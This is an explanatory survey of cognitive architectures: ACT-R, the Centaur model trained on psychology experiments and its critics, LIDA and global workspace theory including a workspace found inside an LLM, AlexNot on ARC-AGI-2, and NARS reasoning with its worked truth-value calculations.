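According to ACT-R, the word "hippie" in a test sentence activates the facts connected with it, but the more facts there are, the weaker each connection is. The strength of each connection is *S* − ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of facts and *S* was 1.5 in this model. The person and the place each have a weight of one third. If each is connected with three facts instead of one, activation therefore falls by (2/3) × ln 3 = 0.73, which roughly doubles the retrieval time. Practice speeds up retrieval by raising base-level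 activation. By the end, participants recognised the sentences with the most competing facts faster than they had first recognised those with the fewest.

From the data, the researchers estimated 597 milliseconds for reading and responding and an *F* of 890 milliseconds. The model's predictions then correlated with people's times at *r* = 0.986, where 1 is a perfect match. The two estimates only shift and stretch the predicted times, so they cannot have produced that correlation. When Ganeriwala and colleagues built the fan task in ACT-R and Soar in 2026, these equations slowed the ACT-R model, but the researchers had to make the Soar model take extra decision cycles when several memories matched.

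Researchers still make this kind of fit after seeing the data. Anderson's team wanted to make predictions in advance, and came closer to that with a simulation of an air-defence officer's job on a warship. Sixteen participants found aircraft on a radar screen, identified them and entered the answers with function keys. Over two days they improved from 12.1 correct identifications per session to 30.4, out of a possible 32. The ACT-R model received the same instructions in simplified wording and converted them into rules as it practised. The researchers fitted only two of its settings to the task.

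The model's learning curves followed people's fairly closely for each part of the job. Its time for the final keystroke fell from 1.738 seconds to 0.3 seconds. At first it had to retrieve the instruction, search the menu for "save" and read the label. Later it used a learned rule to press the key without those steps. The model had an unfair advantage over people because it never forgot the instructions.

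One weakness in ACT-R's record is that modellers have a lot of freedom. They usually write the rules themselves, and the threshold and *F* differ considerably from model to model. Stocco and colleagues also criticise how researchers judge the results. Most report a correlation or an average error. Likelihood, the probability that a model would have produced the data observed in people, is a stricter measure, but none of the 15 ACT-R journal papers from the previous two years used it to evaluate a model.

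### The Cognitive Tutors

The theory's main practical use has been in education. Anderson's group developed the Cognitive Tutors, programs that teach subjects such as algebra by comparing each step a student takes with production rules, some correct and others representing common mistakes. If a student turns 3*x* + 5 = 20 into 3*x* = 25, the tutor can recognise that the student moved a number across the equals sign without changing its sign, and give a relevant hint. It also estimates which rules the student has mastered and chooses further problems accordingly.

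The tutors use the theory's idea that a skill consists of many small rules that people learn one by one. They do not simulate a whole mind with buffers and 50-millisecond cycles. The RAND Corporation ran a large randomised trial of the algebra tutor in American schools and published the results in 2014. It found no clear benefit in the first year and a modest one for high-school students in the second.

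### Centaur, a language model trained on experiments

An LLM can compete with ACT-R at modeling human cognition if researchers train it to predict what people do, including their mistakes. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents such a model, Centaur. Its training data, Psych-101, consists of plain-English transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. A typical transcript contains instructions for choosing between two slot machines, followed by each choice the participant made and the points it earned.

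The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They left its weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor and penalised only errors in predicting participants' choices.

The team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its score was the average of −log *p*, the penalty used in ordinary LLM training, so lower is better. They also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data.

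| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | No comparison |

A score of 0.44 is equivalent to giving the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments that had one for comparison. The gap is largest in the task with three options, but the cognitive model was poor there, since random guessing would score 1.10. The cognitive models that Binz and colleagues name are specialized, such as prospect theory for gambles and reinforcement learning for repeated choices. The comparison therefore does not show how Centaur would compare with ACT-R.

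Centaur could also help to predict how long people take to respond. Binz and colleagues measured its uncertainty about each choice and related this to nearly four million response times, since people are slower when the options are closely matched. Statistical models based on Centaur's uncertainty explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for those based on the cognitive models' uncertainty. An ACT-R model predicts a time by adding up the durations of its own steps, but Centaur does not generate times, so the researchers had to fit the relationship between its uncertainty and response time to the data.

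### The objections

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues wrote that nobody had severely tested Centaur on the effects that matter most to psychological theory, that it lacks the basic limits of a human mind, and that even a successful prediction would not amount to an explanation. In a *Science* article that Kritik Bakis republished as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Bowers said that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that prompts could get it to respond in one millisecond. ACT-R's standard settings rule out a one-millisecond response, because a single rule takes 50 milliseconds. ACT-R's decaying activation would also make 256 digits very hard to retain.

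Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur was using shortcuts by removing information from the four tasks on which it had done best. In one condition they deleted the instructions, in another they replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, and in a third they deleted everything except the list of choices. Centaur's predictions became worse each time, but they still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in the first two conditions and on two tasks in the third. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers, and does not really understand the instructions.

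Two of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. When the instructions were removed, the transcripts still described the options and the rewards. In the false-instruction condition, the earlier choices in each transcript showed that the person was not following the instruction, so a good predictor should have ignored it too. The result from choices alone is stronger evidence. It shows that a model can score high on some of these tasks with very little knowledge of what the person was doing.

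Researchers also tested whether Centaur could stand in for human participants. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that after researchers reworded moral scenarios, LLMs no longer matched people's answers consistently. Centaur and Llama came closer than two older OpenAI models, but not close enough to replace participants. Musslick (2025) judged Centaur a significant step in predicting behaviour, though not yet a reliable simulator. A predictor is given a person's previous choices before each new one, while a simulator has to continue from its own. Binz's team ran Centaur as a simulator on three tasks. In one, it averaged 54.12 points, close to the human average of 52.78.

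When the model was published, Binz responded that other researchers should test it. He told Whalen, in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*, that this was probably the worst version of Centaur there would ever be. A successor to the dataset, Psych-201, has since appeared in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), with 208,021 participants and more studies of children and of different cultures. As its title indicates, the further training that turns an LLM into a useful assistant makes it a worse model of people. Some doubts about generalisation remain even with larger datasets. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which trains smaller models on Psych-101, notes that nobody has tested whether they extrapolate to conditions with more extreme outcomes than any in the data.

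### Predicting behaviour and explaining it

Bowers compared the problem to an analogue clock and a digital clock that show the same time. Reading the time reveals nothing about the gears or circuits inside. Similarly, Centaur might predict that people will be slow to recognise the sentence about the hippie without showing why. In ACT-R, the delay occurs because the activation of the word "hippie" is divided among several facts. This explanation has other implications that an experiment could disprove, for example that extra practice should make up for the competition between facts.

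*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the strongest form of this objection, calling Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". It argues that the same method could fit almost any data with some statistical regularity, including data that no mind produced. Binz's team had found that Centaur predicted people's decisions in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial agent's with only 35%. This shows that the trained model is specific to people, but it does not answer the objection, which is about what the method could learn from other data.

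*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that similar outputs can come from very different processes, so Centaur's supporters need to defend the assumption that matching behaviour is enough. Binz and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity, which predicted brain scans better than Llama's did. This is some evidence of shared structure, but it does not identify a mechanism.

ACT-R is open to the same criticism. Its explanations are clear enough to be proved wrong, but a close fit to the data does not prove them right, especially when the modeller has chosen the rules. A specialist model that predicts people's behaviour less well than Centaur does fails to capture something about that behaviour, even if its mechanism is appealing.

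Binz's team used Centaur's predictions to find what a simpler model was missing. In the experiment they studied, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The team gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, an LLM trained to reason, which generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. A formal model of this strategy scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The team then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formal model had not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. A revised model that weighed both considerations together scored 71.7, and a person can understand it. Using Centaur as a standard of accuracy for simple models that explain behaviour is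 better than treating it as a theory.

### Translating models between ACT-R and Soar

LLMs might also help build cognitive models. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate a model between ACT-R and Soar. A reliable translator would let researchers reuse each other's models and check whether a result depends on the architecture. The cognitive model only had to start counting, add one repeatedly and stop at the right number. The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o and made six attempts in each direction.

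Translating from Soar to ACT-R required flattening Soar's nested working memory into chunks with fixed slots and writing explicit rules for steps that Soar takes automatically, such as resolving an impasse. In the other direction, an ACT-R rule that checked several buffers at once had to become a sequence of Soar operators.

The researchers report syntax errors in 67% of ChatGPT's first translations into Soar and 72% of those into ACT-R. Some drafts put information in the wrong slot or referred to buffers that do not exist. Experts pointed out the mistakes, and ChatGPT revised its code. It did better when the prompts explained the architecture and split the job into steps, such as defining the memory structures before writing the rules. Every translation ran and counted correctly after an average of 2.5 rounds for Soar and 2.2 for ACT-R. These figures are rough, since 72% of six attempts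 is not a whole number.

The study shows that the older models could produce a useful draft for an expert to correct. Its results are a poor guide to what LLMs can do in late 2026, and counting involves little of what distinguishes the two architectures. The experts accepted a translation if it ran, kept the task's logic and gave the right count. They did not require it to take as long as a person would or make the same mistakes, so a translation could pass while losing the predictions that ACT-R is designed to make.

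## LIDA: competition for attention in a global workspace

ACT-R's buffers are narrow because people can attend to only a little at a time. Stan Franklin designed his whole architecture, LIDA, around the same limit. He took this idea from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988.

According to the theory, the mind consists of many specialised processes, such as those that recognise faces, analyse sentences or keep the body upright. They run in parallel, mostly without awareness, and have little direct contact with each other. Groups of processes compete to put their information into a global workspace, which holds very little at once. The winning group's information then goes out to all the other processes, and any that can help respond. Baars compared this to a theatre in which a spotlight falls on one part of the stage and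 a large audience watches from the dark. On this account, people are conscious of whatever is in the workspace.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version of the theory for the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that a stimulus people fail to notice produces a brief wave of activity in specialised circuits. If people notice it, activity suddenly spreads across much of the brain about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears.

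The theory also gives software designers a way to make many separate programs work together. They don't have to list in advance which programs a new situation will need, because every program receives the broadcast and the relevant ones respond.

### IDA and the Navy's job assignments

Franklin's group built the theory into IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent. The US Navy employed about 280 people, called detailers, to find sailors a new post at the end of each tour of duty. IDA was meant to automate that job, starting with the detailers who dealt with aircraft technicians, as Franklin explains in *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* (2003).

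A sailor would email IDA a name, social security number and pay grade, and perhaps a preferred place or kind of training. IDA recognised a few dozen types of message from surface features of the text. It looked up the sailor's personnel record and searched the Navy's list of open jobs for suitable ones. It then scored each job with a weighted sum that reflected the sailor's preferences, the job's requirements, moving costs and the Navy's sixty or so policies. Starting with the highest-scoring job, IDA worked out a timetable of leave, travel and training to check that the sailor could arrive when needed.

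IDA used the global workspace to decide which job to offer. The system contained many codelets, small programs that each had one task. One codelet might give most weight to moving costs and propose the second job on the list because the move would be cheap. IDA broadcast the proposal to all the other codelets. If none of them objected or proposed a different job within a set time, a timekeeper codelet marked the job as one to offer. Two codelets could keep proposing rival jobs, but each repetition had less activation and so less chance of reaching the workspace. The timekeeper also gradually shortened the time allowed for objections. The procedure follows the psychologist William James, who thought that people act on any idea that comes to mind unless an opposing idea stops them.

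IDA then emailed the offer. The sailor could refuse it, ask for another job, or ask to wait for the next list. A negotiation might take half a dozen messages. If the two sides could not agree, IDA assigned a job anyway.

Franklin reported that IDA could do everything a detailer did except write the final orders, but its only test conversations were with detailers playing sailors. Two years into the five-year project, the Navy had changed its plans and asked for a separate software agent for each of its more than 300,000 sailors. Franklin gave no success rate for IDA and did not compare its choices with those of human detailers. The tests show that a workspace design could carry out a complicated office job, but not how well it did so.

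Franklin expected the same technology to automate the work of travel agents, loan officers and many others who deal with clients and databases. Each new job would have needed more hand-built knowledge, a requirement that also limited Soar. An LLM reduces that requirement because it can read a client's email without a prepared list of message types.

### The LIDA cycle

LIDA adds learning, the "L" in its name, to IDA's design. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) proposes that all human thought consists of repeated cycles like LIDA's, and uses brain studies to estimate how long each phase takes.

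The cycle begins with perception. Feature detectors process sensory input and activate nodes that represent familiar objects and categories. This phase ends 80 to 100 milliseconds after a stimulus appears.

LIDA next builds a model of the current situation in its workspace, a working memory separate from the global workspace. New percepts join what remains from earlier cycles, and LIDA uses both to retrieve related facts and past events. Attention codelets search this material for anything worth attending to, such as something new or urgent. When a codelet finds a match, it forms a coalition with the relevant information and brings it to the global workspace, where coalitions compete. LIDA then broadcasts the winning coalition's content to the rest of the system. Madl and colleagues estimate that this broadcast starts 200 to 280 milliseconds after the stimulus, which leaves roughly 100 to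 200 milliseconds for building the model and for the competition.

The broadcast starts action selection. Procedural memory supplies the actions that fit the situation, and another module chooses the one that best serves the agent's goals. This step takes 60 to 110 milliseconds, so a full cycle lasts 260 to 390 milliseconds. The broadcast also triggers learning, for which Madl and colleagues gave no separate duration. LIDA can add new objects and associations to its perceptual memory, record the event in episodic memory, and learn new actions or strengthen old ones.

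Cycles can overlap as long as the agent is conscious of only one thing at a time. A later paper on LIDA, *Embodied Intelligence*, gives a wider range of 200 to 500 milliseconds for a cycle. That is several times longer than ACT-R's 50-millisecond cycle, but an ACT-R cycle covers only one rule, while a LIDA cycle covers everything from sensing to choosing an action.

The estimates are rough, and many of those for action selection come from subtracting one time from another. In one study, brain activity linked to attention appeared at 220 milliseconds and activity that matched the person's decision at 300, so Madl and colleagues inferred that action selection took 80 milliseconds. This assumes that the earlier signal marks the broadcast, which someone who doubts the theory need not accept. Most of the experiments used very simple tasks that required no recall, and the researchers warned that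 harder tasks could take much longer.

### A light and a button

Madl and colleagues built an agent that watches a light and has to press a button as soon as the light turns from red to green. It checks the light every 20 simulated milliseconds and runs its feature detectors every 30. When the light changes, the green detector activates the green-light node. Once the activation passes a threshold, a copy of the node enters the workspace. An attention codelet, which runs every 200 milliseconds, finds the copy and takes it to the global workspace, and the broadcast follows. Procedural memory, which runs every 110 milliseconds, responds with the one action that fits a green light, and the agent presses the button.

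Over 30 trials the agent took 283 milliseconds on average, compared with about 200 for people. Madl and colleagues attribute most of the difference to expectation, since people prepare to respond before the light changes, which LIDA could not yet do.

The result is weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers had chosen the 200- and 110-millisecond intervals to match human data. The task also involved no competition for attention, because only one coalition ever reached the global workspace. If an alarm had sounded when the light changed, a second codelet could have formed a coalition for the alarm. The agent would then have pressed the button in that cycle only if the green light's coalition had won.

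A second agent provided a better test by repeating an experiment by the psychologist Alan Allport, in which a line jumps rapidly through 12 positions on a screen. Viewers adjust the speed until they see all 12 lines at once and no movement. If awareness consisted of separate moments, people who started with a fast display and slowed it down should stop at half the cycle time of people who started with a slow one and sped it up. In one version, people's averages were 81.4 and 95.5 milliseconds, much closer than that theory predicts. The LIDA agent stopped at 96 milliseconds in both directions. The agent avoids the theory's wrong prediction because an important percept can remain conscious from one moment to the next.

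Neither agent needed episodic or declarative memory, and neither experiment tested learning, LIDA's main addition to IDA. The 2011 paper calls the software both "almost completely implemented" and "partially implemented". The memory for detailed motor commands did not exist, and procedural memory and action selection were still being developed. *Cognitive modeling, ecological psychology, and musical improvisation*, a later paper, still describes LIDA as "conceptual and partially computational". LIDA produced reusable software, models of laboratory experiments and a broader theory than IDA's, but these agents did nothing as complex as negotiating a sailor's next job.

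### Could a language agent have a global workspace?

A language agent is an LLM inside software that gives it memory, goals and a way to act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, argue that if global workspace theory is correct, it would be easy to build a language agent with conscious experiences. They consider IDA and its predecessor CMattie, a program that scheduled university seminars, less convincing candidates for consciousness, because both were simple and their abilities could not grow without significant changes to their architecture.

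They set four conditions. The system must have specialised modules that work in parallel. The modules' information must compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace, and both the modules and the current contents of the workspace must influence what gets through. The workspace must maintain and process what it receives, including by making it more coherent. It must then broadcast the results to enough of the modules.

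Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example is a group of LLM-controlled characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each character keeps its observations, beliefs and plans in a single record. The two philosophers conclude that the characters probably do not qualify, because everything enters the record without competition and it is unclear whether the characters have separate modules. They propose, but did not build, a design with one module for perception, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans. A function would regularly select 50 items that could enter a central workspace. Ten would be the most salient perceptions, and the other 40 would be the beliefs, desires and plans that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency.

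One objection is that a network of about five neurons could nearly meet the conditions, yet hardly anyone would call it conscious. Another is that researchers have mainly used the theory to explain which information is conscious in a person, so it may not settle which systems are conscious at all. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have some sympathy with both objections, but reply that critics should name the missing ingredient and show that language agents lack it. That is a reasonable request, but something could still be missing even if critics can't name it.

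The conditions are also permissive. In an influential list of their own from 2023, Patrick Butlin and colleagues require the workspace to have a limited capacity. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini drop that requirement because a person whose working memory grew to ten thousand items would presumably still be conscious. Their design could easily include a limit, however.

An agent might organise information in this way without having any experiences, and the organisation matters more for comparing architectures. A box labelled "workspace" in a diagram is not enough to show that an architecture is organised this way. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) points out that neither good performance nor failure after the shared channel is removed reveals what the channel carries. In one earlier study, translation agents drifted away from the intermediate language they were supposed to use.

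### A workspace that emerged in training

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) provides more direct evidence from inside an LLM. The researchers looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. They averaged each pattern's effect over a thousand texts to find what the model was generally ready to talk about, not just what it was about to write. They called this set of patterns the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity in any layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

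In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, Claude named the language as French and gave the country's old currency as the franc instead of the peseta, but it continued the passage in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the J-space altogether, Claude still wrote fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning. This fits Baars's distinction between routine processing and the small amount of information available for any purpose.

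Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has the full architecture described by global workspace theory. Claude has no clearly separate input modules, and the broadcast happens during a single pass through the network, without the feedback loops found in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, who discussed the work with the Anthropic team before publication, called the work a landmark. They also noted that Claude lacks a lasting episodic memory, because a conversation does not change its connections.

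The finding supports Franklin's view that a general-purpose system benefits from a shared workspace, but it weakens the case for building one by hand, since Anthropic did not design the J-space. LIDA is also designed to learn something lasting from every broadcast, which Claude's network does not do.

### AlexNot

The theory also inspired AlexNot, a program without neural networks that Case and Danger (2026) describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has a different rule for changing grids, which the solver has to work out from a few before-and-after examples and apply to a new grid.

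AlexNot uses an evolutionary search to find short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by pattern-matchers for basic concepts such as movement and counting. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, at $0.000035 each. NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, cost $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Case and Danger then combined the two systems.

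The leading LLM-based systems now score far higher. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used an open LLM on the competition's limited hardware. The scores below come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little.

| System | Approach | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic program search | Public evaluation set | 13.33% |
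| NVARC | Neural network | Private evaluation set, 2025 | 24.0% |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | Both | Kaggle leaderboard | 31.53% |
| Frieder's system | LLM agents that write and test programs | Kaggle public leaderboard, 2026 | 87.22% |

EconoTimes reported on 6 December 2026 that Yi-Chia Chen had won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize with a score of 91.25% on hidden grid puzzles (*Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*).

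AlexNot's strengths are its very low cost and fully human-readable reasoning. Its score is a weak test of global workspace theory, because the score also depends on the search method and the built-in concepts. Case and Danger write that "we do not think our field should return to pure-symbolic AI", and argue for combining symbolic and neural methods. Frieder's system does this to some extent, because its LLM agents solve the puzzles by writing explicit programs and testing them.

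## NARS: reasoning with limited knowledge and resources

In Pei Wang's view, an intelligent system never knows enough about its problems or has enough time to work through them fully, and intelligence is the ability to cope with these limits. They are broader than the limits on attention built into ACT-R and LIDA. Wang has worked on this idea since his doctoral research and puts it into practice in his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). NARS uses a single logic for learning, planning, remembering and deciding, while Soar and LIDA divide these tasks among several mechanisms.

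### Intelligence as adaptation

Wang (2025), in *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, describes the essence of intelligence as "adapting to the environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources". The second half of that phrase is known as the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources, or AIKR. Under this assumption, a system must run on fixed processing power and memory, however much it learns. It must work in real time, where new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be useless. It must also accept any task that its language can express, including a question it knows nothing about or a fact that contradicts its beliefs.

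Most software is deliberately designed not to meet these demands. A sorting program, for example, follows a procedure that always works and runs until it finishes. Wang would not call it intelligent, however useful it is. A system under AIKR cannot guarantee correct answers, so he judges it by "relative rationality", meaning that a conclusion is rational if it is the best the system could reach with the knowledge and time it had.

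The word "non-axiomatic" comes from the same assumption. An axiom is a statement that no later evidence can overturn. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, another of Wang's introductions, observes that most AI reasoning systems revise parts of mathematical logic and keep the rest unchanged. NARS treats everything it has learned as open to revision.

Wang's definition sets no minimum level of ability. A newly started NARS would count as intelligent even though it could do almost nothing and would score near zero on Nilsson's test of how many paid jobs a machine could do. An LLM would do far better on that test but meets only part of Wang's definition. It runs on finite hardware and accepts almost any task stated in words, but its weights do not normally adapt to experience.

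### Truth as a summary of evidence

NARS stores knowledge in a formal language called Narsese. Its simplest statement links two terms, as in "robin → bird", which means that a robin is a kind of bird. Each statement has two numbers that summarise the evidence for it. If *w*⁺ is the amount of positive evidence and *w* is the total, positive and negative, then

*f* = *w*⁺/*w*  and  *c* = *w*/(*w* + *k*)

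Here *f* is the frequency, *c* is the confidence and *k* is a constant, usually 1. Suppose a system has seen ten swans, nine of them white. The frequency of "swans are white" is 0.9 and the confidence is 10/11, or 0.91. After a hundred swans, ninety of them white, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence is 0.99.

Confidence measures how far new evidence could move the frequency. An eleventh swan would change the frequency to either 9/11 or 10/11. These values differ by about 0.09, which is 1 minus the confidence. A statement with no evidence has a confidence of zero, which is how NARS represents ignorance. A false statement has a frequency near zero and a high confidence. No finite amount of evidence brings confidence to 1, so no belief can become an axiom.

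NARS rarely counts cases one by one like this. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) explains that truth values come from the input or from inference, and that the evidence formulas define what the numbers mean, much as a standard defines a unit of length. A user who enters "a robin is a bird" with a confidence of 0.9 gives the statement the weight of nine observations.

### One syllogism, rearranged

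In deduction, NARS multiplies the frequencies of the two premises to get the new frequency, and multiplies both frequencies and both confidences to get the new confidence. From "robin is a bird" (frequency 1.0, confidence 0.9) and "bird is a flyer" (0.9, 0.9), it derives "robin is a flyer" with frequency 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9 and confidence 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Confidence in the conclusion keeps falling as the chain of uncertain premises gets longer.

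When two sources give different values for the same statement, NARS pools their evidence in an operation called revision. Suppose one source gives (1.0, 0.9) and another gives (0.5, 0.5). The first is equivalent to nine pieces of evidence, all positive, and the second to one piece, half positive. Pooling them gives 9.5 positive pieces out of 10, so the revised value is about (0.95, 0.91). This is closer to the first value because the first source has more evidence, and confidence rises slightly because the total is larger.

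Revision is valid only if the two sources are independent. Otherwise a system could derive a belief from itself, combine the result with the original, and increase its confidence in the belief with every repetition. So each statement has a stamp listing the inputs it came from, and NARS does not combine statements whose stamps overlap.

Induction and abduction use the same three terms as the deduction above but swap the conclusion with one of the premises. Induction generalises from a case, and abduction infers a possible classification or explanation.

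| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Robin is a bird (1.0, 0.9); bird is a flyer (0.9, 0.9) | Robin is a flyer (0.9, 0.73) |
| Induction | Robin is a bird (1.0, 0.9); robin is a flyer (1.0, 0.9) | Bird is a flyer (1.0, 0.45) |
| Abduction | Robin is a flyer (1.0, 0.9); bird is a flyer (0.9, 0.9) | Robin is a bird (1.0, 0.42) |

The last two conclusions have low confidence because one shared case can supply at most one piece of evidence. For the induction, the amount of evidence is 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the confidence is 0.81/(0.81 + 1) ≈ 0.45. With *k* at 1, a single induction or abduction cannot have a confidence above 0.5. Further cases, such as more robins, sparrows and gulls, would raise the confidence through revision.

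Abduction often produces false conclusions. Given that bats fly, NARS would conclude that a bat is a bird, also at (1.0, 0.42). If a user then enters "a bat is a bird" as false, at (0.0, 0.9), the guess counts as only 0.73 pieces of evidence against the user's nine, and the revised frequency is 0.07. NARS can tolerate bad guesses because their confidence is low enough for ordinary evidence to overturn them.

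These formulas leave out how common birds and flying animals are, although a probabilistic calculation would need those rates before treating flight as a sign of being a bird. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain* (2024) traces the formulas to conceptual principles, including not assuming prior probabilities, and contrasts them with OpenCog's probabilistic logic. Because it needs no priors, NARS can start reasoning about a new subject at once, but its basic rules can't use these rates even when they are known.

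The full logic has nine levels, listed in *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a language for programming NARS agents. The first two handle statements like the ones above. Later levels add sets and relations, then "if–then" statements and variables, then time, actions and goals. The ninth covers self-monitoring.

### Which inference to do next

A few thousand beliefs allow millions of possible inferences, and a system with limited time must skip most of them. NARS sorts its knowledge into concepts. The concept "bird" holds every belief that mentions birds and the current tasks about them. A task may be a fact to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. At each step, NARS chooses a concept, a task and a belief by priority, applies the rules that fit and stores the results as new tasks.

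Suppose a user asks whether robins fly. If NARS has no direct belief about this, it can work backwards to a new question, whether a robin is a bird, and reach an answer by deduction. It reports that answer immediately. If the question keeps enough priority, NARS may later find independent evidence and report a better answer. NARS has no fixed procedure for a given question and never reaches a point where it has considered everything. It may give a worse answer to the same question when many other tasks compete for time.

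Hammer and Lofthouse, in *'OpenNARS for Applications'* (2020), give exact rules for one version of this process. Their program, known as ONA, keeps its current events in a queue of fixed size. A newly derived statement gets a priority equal to the product of four numbers: the priority of the event that triggered the inference, the priority of the concept involved, the expectation of the conclusion and a factor that favours short statements. Expectation combines frequency and confidence into one number:

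expectation = *c*(*f* − ½) + ½

For "robin is a flyer" (0.9, 0.729), the expectation is 0.79. The statement has three parts, two terms and a link, so its length factor is ½. If the triggering event has priority 1 and the concept has priority 0.8, the conclusion enters the queue with priority 1 × 0.8 × 0.79 × ½ = 0.32. Priorities then decay, so older items become less important unless something raises their priority again.

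Long-term memory also has a fixed size. When it is full, ONA deletes the least useful concept. Usefulness depends on the number of times ONA has used the concept divided by one plus the time since its last use. A concept used ten times, most recently four steps ago, scores 10/5 = 2, while one used three times, most recently just now, scores 3/1 = 3. Unlike forgetting in ACT-R, this deletion is permanent, so ONA may lose concepts it later needs.

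The choice of control method can matter as much as the logic. In one of Hammer and Lofthouse's tests, a system that knows the properties of various objects has to turn a screw without a screwdriver. The solution is to melt a toothbrush and reshape it. ONA consistently found this solution within 30 inference steps. The older OpenNARS program, which had much the same logic but chose its premises partly at random, often needed 100,000 or more.

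### From street cameras to Pong

OpenNARS is the research group's main open-source implementation. In its best-known application, it used the output of an object tracker to label the regions in street-camera footage and identify jaywalking pedestrians. It worked across many different cameras with a little general background knowledge and none specific to any scene.

ONA is a rewrite in the programming language C for robots and other practical uses. In a test with drawn shapes, a neural network recognised the shapes and ONA answered questions such as "What is left of the unfilled circle?" Its answers were correct 80% of the time over ten trials, each with 20 example inputs and a limit of 50 inference steps. In another test, ONA observed a user activating two switches, worked out a general rule and activated a third switch by itself.

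Both programs also played the video game Pong for 24 hours. OpenNARS hit the ball 2.5 times for every miss and took two minutes to learn. ONA hit it 156.6 times for every miss and learned in under ten seconds, even though its version of the game had a faster ball and an extra action. The harder conditions make ONA's improvement more impressive, but the two scores can't be compared exactly.

ONA learns to act by collecting evidence for rules of the form "if *A* has just happened and the system does *X*, then *B* will follow". Each time *A* and *X* occur, ONA adds a little negative evidence in advance. If *B* follows, ONA adds positive evidence that outweighs it. This way, ONA doesn't need a time limit for judging that *B* has failed to occur. To achieve *B*, ONA chooses the action with the highest expectation, provided it passes a threshold. If no action does, ONA works backwards by making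 the conditions of its rules into subgoals. At first it has no rules, so it tries actions at random.

Using expectation keeps lucky accidents from dominating ONA's choice of actions. An action that has worked in its only attempt has the value (1.0, 0.5) and an expectation of 0.75. One that has worked nine times in ten has an expectation of 0.86, so ONA selects it over the first.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

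In *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, Hammer (2022) compared ONA with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning from 1989 that is similar to the one Soar uses. Hammer's version of Q-learning kept a table with an estimated value for every combination of situation and action. Both programs received the same inputs, and each ran ten times on every task, for 10,000 steps per run.

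| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Hits as a share of shots | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a "stop" action | Balls hit as a share of all balls | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without "stop" | Balls hit as a share of all balls | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot in a simulated grid | Food items collected | 91 | 87 |

Three of the four results are close to a tie. Hammer writes that Q-learning was slightly ahead at the end of the robot task, although his table favours ONA.

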